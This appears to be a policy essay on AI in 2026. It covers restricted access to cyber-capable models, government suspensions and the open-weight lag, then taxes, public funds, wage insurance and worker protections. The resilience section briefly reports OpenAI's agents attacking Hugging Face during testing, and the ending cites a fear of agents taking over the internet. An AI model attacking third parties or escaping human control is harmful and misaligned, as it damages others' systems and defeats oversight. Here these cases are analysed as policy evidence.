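Access has also become an issue inside the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, most of which were still unrepaired when it made the announcement.

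Soon afterwards, the company was investigating claims that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, Security Management reported. A list of approved users restricts access only if the model is secure enough to keep others out.

OpenAI made a similar division in September. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. The companies chose these groups themselves and favoured organisations whose software many others depend on. That is a sensible way to repair the most software quickly, but it does less for a hospital with old equipment that no large company maintains.

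In June the Commerce Department, citing risks to national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They cite two legal scholars who find such government by negotiation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

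The order showed that officials can cut off a frontier model without a new law. It is much harder to judge whether this made anyone safer. A few weeks is long enough to fix a particular safeguard, but because the talks were informal, outsiders have little to check. A parliamentary committee could confirm when access stopped and resumed, but it could judge whether the suspension worked only if its purpose had been stated.

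### What a few months are worth

A restricted model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get something as good. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that in mid-2026 leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

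The comparison covers cyber skills. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, the institute tested whether models could find security flaws, analyse encryption and carry out longer attacks on their own. The institute warned that open models could help attackers exploit flaws before organisations repair them.

If the lag is four to seven months from April 2026, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between August and November. The lag may be longer, because the institute's figure comes from closed models that Chinese companies could mostly use and learn from, whereas few people could use Mythos. Tom's Hardware later reported that Chinese releases still fell short of expectations in cybersecurity. This fits the idea that restricting a model also slows those who copy it, but a single model is not much evidence.

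The value of warning time depends on how fast people fix vulnerable computers. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. After four months, 25% would still be vulnerable, and after seven months, about 9% would be. Losing three months of warning would therefore leave nearly three times as many targets.

Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write and test a repair, and then thousands of organisations have to install it, some on machines that they cannot easily switch off. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

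This gives restricted access a standard of success that promises of safety usually lack. Officials can count how many serious flaws the approved users found, how many they repaired, and what share of hospitals, banks and power companies had installed the repairs by the time a comparable open-weight model appeared. In their announcements, the companies tend to emphasise the number of flaws found. That is the least useful of these figures, because the restriction only postpones an attack unless someone repairs the flaw before attackers can find it too.

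### The case for resilience

Some researchers would rather put effort into withstanding attacks if restriction delays the spread of powerful models by only months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They doubt that governments can stop powerful models from spreading, since the cost of building one keeps falling. They also think that trying would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on a few models and the barriers around them.

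They would put many defences at the point of attack instead. A model has no means of checking whether the person requesting a marketing email is a criminal, but an email filter can check the sender and a browser can block a fake website. These defences work against attacks made with any model, including a stolen or foreign one, and attacks made without AI.

This seems largely right for cyberattacks, but some harms have no easy defence. A filter can stop a million fraudulent emails, whereas a new disease may spread for months before a vaccine is ready. The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is also weaker for attacks. A bank may take years to reorganise around AI, but criminals can use it without waiting for institutional approval, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them.

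Governments can both restrict access and strengthen defences. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, along with more spending on cybersecurity and on defences against disease. Restriction gives those defences time to improve, which reduces the harm when restriction fails.

### Who holds the power in the meantime

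Restricting access has a drawback even when it works, because the people who keep access gain power over everyone else. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, warned of this when licensing was only a proposal. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a limited service, such as a chatbot, while the company's staff keep the full version.

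If the full version is very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get it, whether by stealing it, bribing someone or getting promoted to the right job. Those who have it can use it to build better models, so their advantage grows. Howard fears they could become more powerful than any state. He would regulate risky uses, require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, protect places such as chemical laboratories, and encourage open models so that many people can work on defence.

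Part of this has come true. Frontier developers use unreleased models to build their successors, and with Mythos, a private company decided who could defend themselves first. But Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model can do harm only when someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face is a strong counterexample. OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out, so rules limited to customers' uses would not have applied.

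He also expected limits on compute to be impossible to enforce, partly because people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming-type graphics cards for AI this year, according to 80,000 Hours. They still rented advanced chips wherever they could, which suggests that the cards were a poor substitute.

Publishing models would spread power less than Howard hopes, because a company can publish one model while keeping a better one. Outside inspectors and a duty to disclose internal models would address that advantage more directly. An access programme could also have public admission criteria and a fixed date when the restriction lapses unless someone justifies extending it.

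For now, open-weight models from China limit how long any American company can keep a capability to itself. This leaves defenders less time to make repairs, but it also helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. If the chip rule and the defences against distillation work as intended, defenders will have more time, and the companies will also keep exclusive control for longer.

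## Sharing AI's economic gains and losses

A tax office can send everyone a cheque without knowing whether the model that generated the money is safe, so promises about distribution look easier to keep than promises about safety. Compensating the people who lose from AI is harder, because a government first has to identify them, and the best evidence from 2026 does not show who they are.

### What has happened to young workers

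In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them.

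Remote work, rather than AI, may explain part of the gap. Many of the exposed jobs can be done from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners they rarely meet. The economists Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did the same with their payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 18 percentage points to 15.

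Education matters more. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Including interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. However, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at university. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the adjustment is supposed to isolate.

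The gap for young workers is also smaller in national data. In a large government survey, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024 and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data for about the same period. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Total employment shows no sign of mass job losses, and graduate unemployment could stay flat even if the payroll gap is real, because graduates who wanted to write software but now work in shops count as employed.

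A regulator could reasonably conclude that beginners in occupations exposed to AI have a harder time finding work and that AI is probably one of the reasons. That is enough to justify better statistics and some help for all young jobseekers. It would not justify a scheme that pays only people who lost out because of AI, since nobody can tell which rejected applicants a company would have hired without AI.

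### Taxes on profits, sales and computing

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as exploratory. According to Fortune (2026), they include higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and on lasting returns from AI, and perhaps a tax on automated labour. Amodei has proposed taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI displaces workers on a large scale (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*).

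A tax on profits would have raised very little from Anthropic so far. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the notes that investors could convert into shares had risen in value along with the company. But its ordinary operations also lost $693 million.

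Shareholders have gained the most, and the United States generally taxes their gains only when they sell. They can borrow against their shares without selling, and if they die before selling, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to that point. A higher rate on capital gains would give them more reason to delay selling. Once AI companies earn steady profits, they can also transfer the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary to use them.

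*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of models at the point of sale, where companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text. The seller cannot avoid this tax by moving its profits, though it can pass some of the cost on to customers. Customers can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The tax also misses the work that a company's models do for the company itself, because nothing is sold. A tax on compute would cover that work, but it would encourage companies to build data centres abroad, and it would charge a hospital the same amount per chip as a company replacing its call centre.

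### What a 3% levy would pay

Suppose the United States took 3% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and divided it equally among its roughly 342 million residents. Anthropic's 2025 revenue is the most reliable figure available, because auditors have to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, while companies can usually publish half-year figures without an audit.

The other revenue figures are unconfirmed. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion a year. Together, the two companies would take in roughly $135 billion a year.

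| Revenue | Status of the figure | 3% levy | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: $4.585 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus | $138 million | $0.40 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026: $16.286 billion | Half-year accounts in the prospectus | $489 million | $1.43 |
| Both companies, yearly rate: $135 billion | Unconfirmed | $4.05 billion | $12 |
| Ten times that: $1.35 trillion | Hypothetical | $40.5 billion | $118 |

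Neither $12 nor $118 would compensate anyone for a lost career. Paying every resident $1,000 a month from a 3% levy would require about $137 trillion in annual revenue, more than the world economy produces in a year. Even if the government took all $1.35 trillion of the companies' revenue, leaving them nothing to cover their expenses, each resident would get about $3,950 a year.

If it went to fewer people, the same $4.05 billion could pay about 200,000 workers $20,000 each, but officials would have to decide who qualifies. The government also could not simply raise the rate. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, so a 3% levy would have taken more than a quarter of its adjusted operating profit unless customers paid more.

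These sums leave out Google, the chip makers and above all the businesses that use AI, which may end up with most of the gains. A general tax on profits or spending would reach them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that if businesses adopt AI fast enough to put many people out of work, the growth will bring in tax revenue "unimaginable today" (Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026)). The money would then arrive when people needed it, but only if governments taxed profits as effectively as they now tax wages.

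### Public ownership

A government that owns shares in AI companies benefits from their growth before they declare a profit. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no investments. The fund would pass proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, according to The Decoder. If the companies give the fund new shares, existing shareholders pay for it. If the government buys the shares, taxpayers pay, and they bear the loss if the price falls.

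Anthropic (2026) wants to build on the savings accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children at birth. Its economic policy framework would extend them first to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and let shares in AI companies fund them. The company admits that such accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion around the time it filed, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. At the lower valuation, a 5% stake would have been worth about $75 billion, or about $220 for each US resident, which is $25 billion less in total than a week earlier. Because Anthropic does not expect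 to pay a dividend, a public fund with such a stake would, for now, have to sell shares to give people money.

The stake would also bring little influence, because Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. A larger public holding could create a conflict of interest, because a government that depends on AI shares to pay its citizens would lose money if it ordered a company to slow down.

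The usual model for such a fund is Alaska's, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 per resident. Alaska had an advantage that an AI fund would lack, because an oil company cannot move an oil field to another country.

### Insurance for workers

Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If the scheme covers half the loss, a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 and now earns $44,000 gets $8,000 a year for a limited time. In Anthropic's version, the government pays. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work and covers its own cost by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue, but notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. An employer could exploit the scheme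 by offering a low salary and making up the difference in other benefits.

Wage insurance wouldn't help the people in the ADP study, though, because someone who has never been hired has no previous wage to insure. Anthropic separately proposes monthly payments to new jobseekers who have searched for some time without success, but only in a recession with unemployment at around 10%.

That trigger might never go off for young workers. Exposed occupations employed 57% of 22-to-25-year-olds in 2022, so a 21-point shortfall in those occupations equals 12% of the group's jobs. The group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if each missing job left one more person unemployed, and the whole country resembled the sample, the unemployment rate would rise by only about one percentage point. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and underemployment, but a trigger based on youth hiring would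 be more useful.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests responding to unprecedented unemployment with new taxes and ways to share the proceeds, such as a basic income, but the company is less sure of the right answers in that case.

### California's limits on automated dismissal

California took a more modest step on 30 September 2026, when Newsom signed a law that limits how employers use software to discipline or dismiss people. From July 2027, an employer may not rely on the software alone. If it relies mainly on the software, a person has to confirm the decision with other evidence or with the data behind it (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The employee gets a written notice and can ask which of their data the software used. Employers pay for the reviews and face a penalty of $500 per violation, and a court can also award punitive damages.

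An employer may claim that the software only advised a manager, and National Law Review's *California's New Workplace AI Laws* warns that the meaning of "primarily relies" will matter a lot. The legislature anticipated this claim, so once someone shows that an employer used such software, the employer must prove that it did not mainly rely on the software or that it followed the rules. It is harder to stop a manager from approving every recommendation after a glance at the file.

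The California law protects people from being dismissed by AI, but a company can still replace its whole support team with a chatbot if a person makes that decision. It can also stop hiring. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

From January 2027, a companion law, SB 951, will require employers to state in mass layoff notices when automation is a substantial cause, and the state will publish summaries. This should produce the first official count of such layoffs in California. But employers will decide what counts as "substantial", and the count will not include people who were never hired because of automation.

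### Stopping new data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. That law would have to deal with issues such as job losses from automation, electricity bills and environmental damage. In practice Congress would decide whether its new law was good enough, although the bill, read literally, demands an absolute guarantee before construction can resume.

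The bill's main use is as leverage, since companies would have a strong reason to accept a law on sharing the gains if they could not build without one. The bill itself gives nobody any money, and in the meantime the costs would fall on developers, builders and towns that expected tax revenue. People living near planned sites would benefit, and everyone who pays for electricity might too. Existing data centre owners would also gain, because computing would become scarcer and more expensive. Companies could respond by building abroad or by using their existing chips more intensively.

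Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium on AI data centers when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, thought it would give China the lead. The idea has since gained support. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress: No New Data Centers!* lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, among its supporters. Even if Congress passed a moratorium, Trump could veto it.

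### Steering what gets built

Some economists would rather influence the technology itself than compensate people afterwards. Acemoglu has long argued that companies automate too much, partly because of taxes. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a worker who costs $50,000 before tax costs the company $62,500, while software that does the same work for $58,000 before tax costs it $60,900. The company buys the software, and society spends $8,000 more than it needed to.

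Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a more general argument. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it should let companies build whatever produces the most and then share the proceeds. But transfers lose something on the way, through administration, avoidance and weaker incentives. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Technology | Owners | Workers | Total |
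|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces workers | +100 | −40 | +60 |
| Assists workers | +20 | +20 | +40 |

If transfers are free, the first technology is better for everyone, because the owners can give the workers 60 and both groups end up with at least 20. If half of every transfer is lost, the owners must give up 120 to deliver that 60, which is more than they gained, so the second technology is the better choice. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that once machines have made labour worth very little, steering achieves less and governments should put more effort into redistribution.

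In its framework, Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives that slow the displacement of workers if disruption happens faster than the economy can adapt. The rules, like a slowdown in AI development, would have to apply to every company at once.

The main objection to steering is that officials cannot know in advance which uses of AI will replace workers. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers held up for decades. In the ADP data, young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them, and not where they mostly used it to assist their own work. This seems to support steering, but it describes the past, and the pattern for assistance was less clear with newer data on how people use Claude. The same coding tool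 can also make an experienced programmer more productive and remove the reason to hire a junior one.

This is a good argument against a ministry that approves each product, but a weaker one against removing the tax advantage for software, because removing it requires no forecast about any particular use.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Almost all of these plans would share American gains among Americans. If a bank in New York replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI system, Filipino workers lose their wages, and much of the profit goes to companies in the United States. A Public Wealth Fund for American citizens would pay those workers nothing. If the world's 8.3 billion people shared the 3% levy instead, each would get about 49 cents.

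A country without a frontier developer can still tax what AI companies sell there. Canada tried something similar with a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. It dropped the tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country would have even less bargaining power. Many countries also have no way to get money to people quickly, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to an International Labour Organization figure that Anthropic cites.

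### Is distribution the safer promise?

A government that promises everyone $12 can prove that it paid. A promise that workers will not lose from AI is harder to verify, because the estimated loss in the ADP study depends on which other causes the economists account for. This evidence is still much better than any available on catastrophe, since statisticians can observe millions of hiring decisions every year but have no recorded AI catastrophes to study.

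Mistakes are also easier to correct. If a levy raises too little, the legislature can change it the next year. Some harm will last longer, because people who start work in a bad year earn less for years. A study of Canadian graduates found that those who left university in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took up to ten years to catch up. That is a serious loss, but a government has time to notice it and help.

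Correcting how AI's gains and losses are shared requires the power to tax, which AI could weaken. Capital can move abroad, and a government that now relies on taxes from millions of workers might instead depend on a few companies that can threaten to leave. Workers would also have less bargaining power, because a strike achieves little when the employer no longer needs them.

Every policy here also depends on people staying in control of AI. If a swarm of agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, governments could not tax it. Taxing companies works only if they keep accounts and obey courts, and a public fund is useful only while its shares have value.
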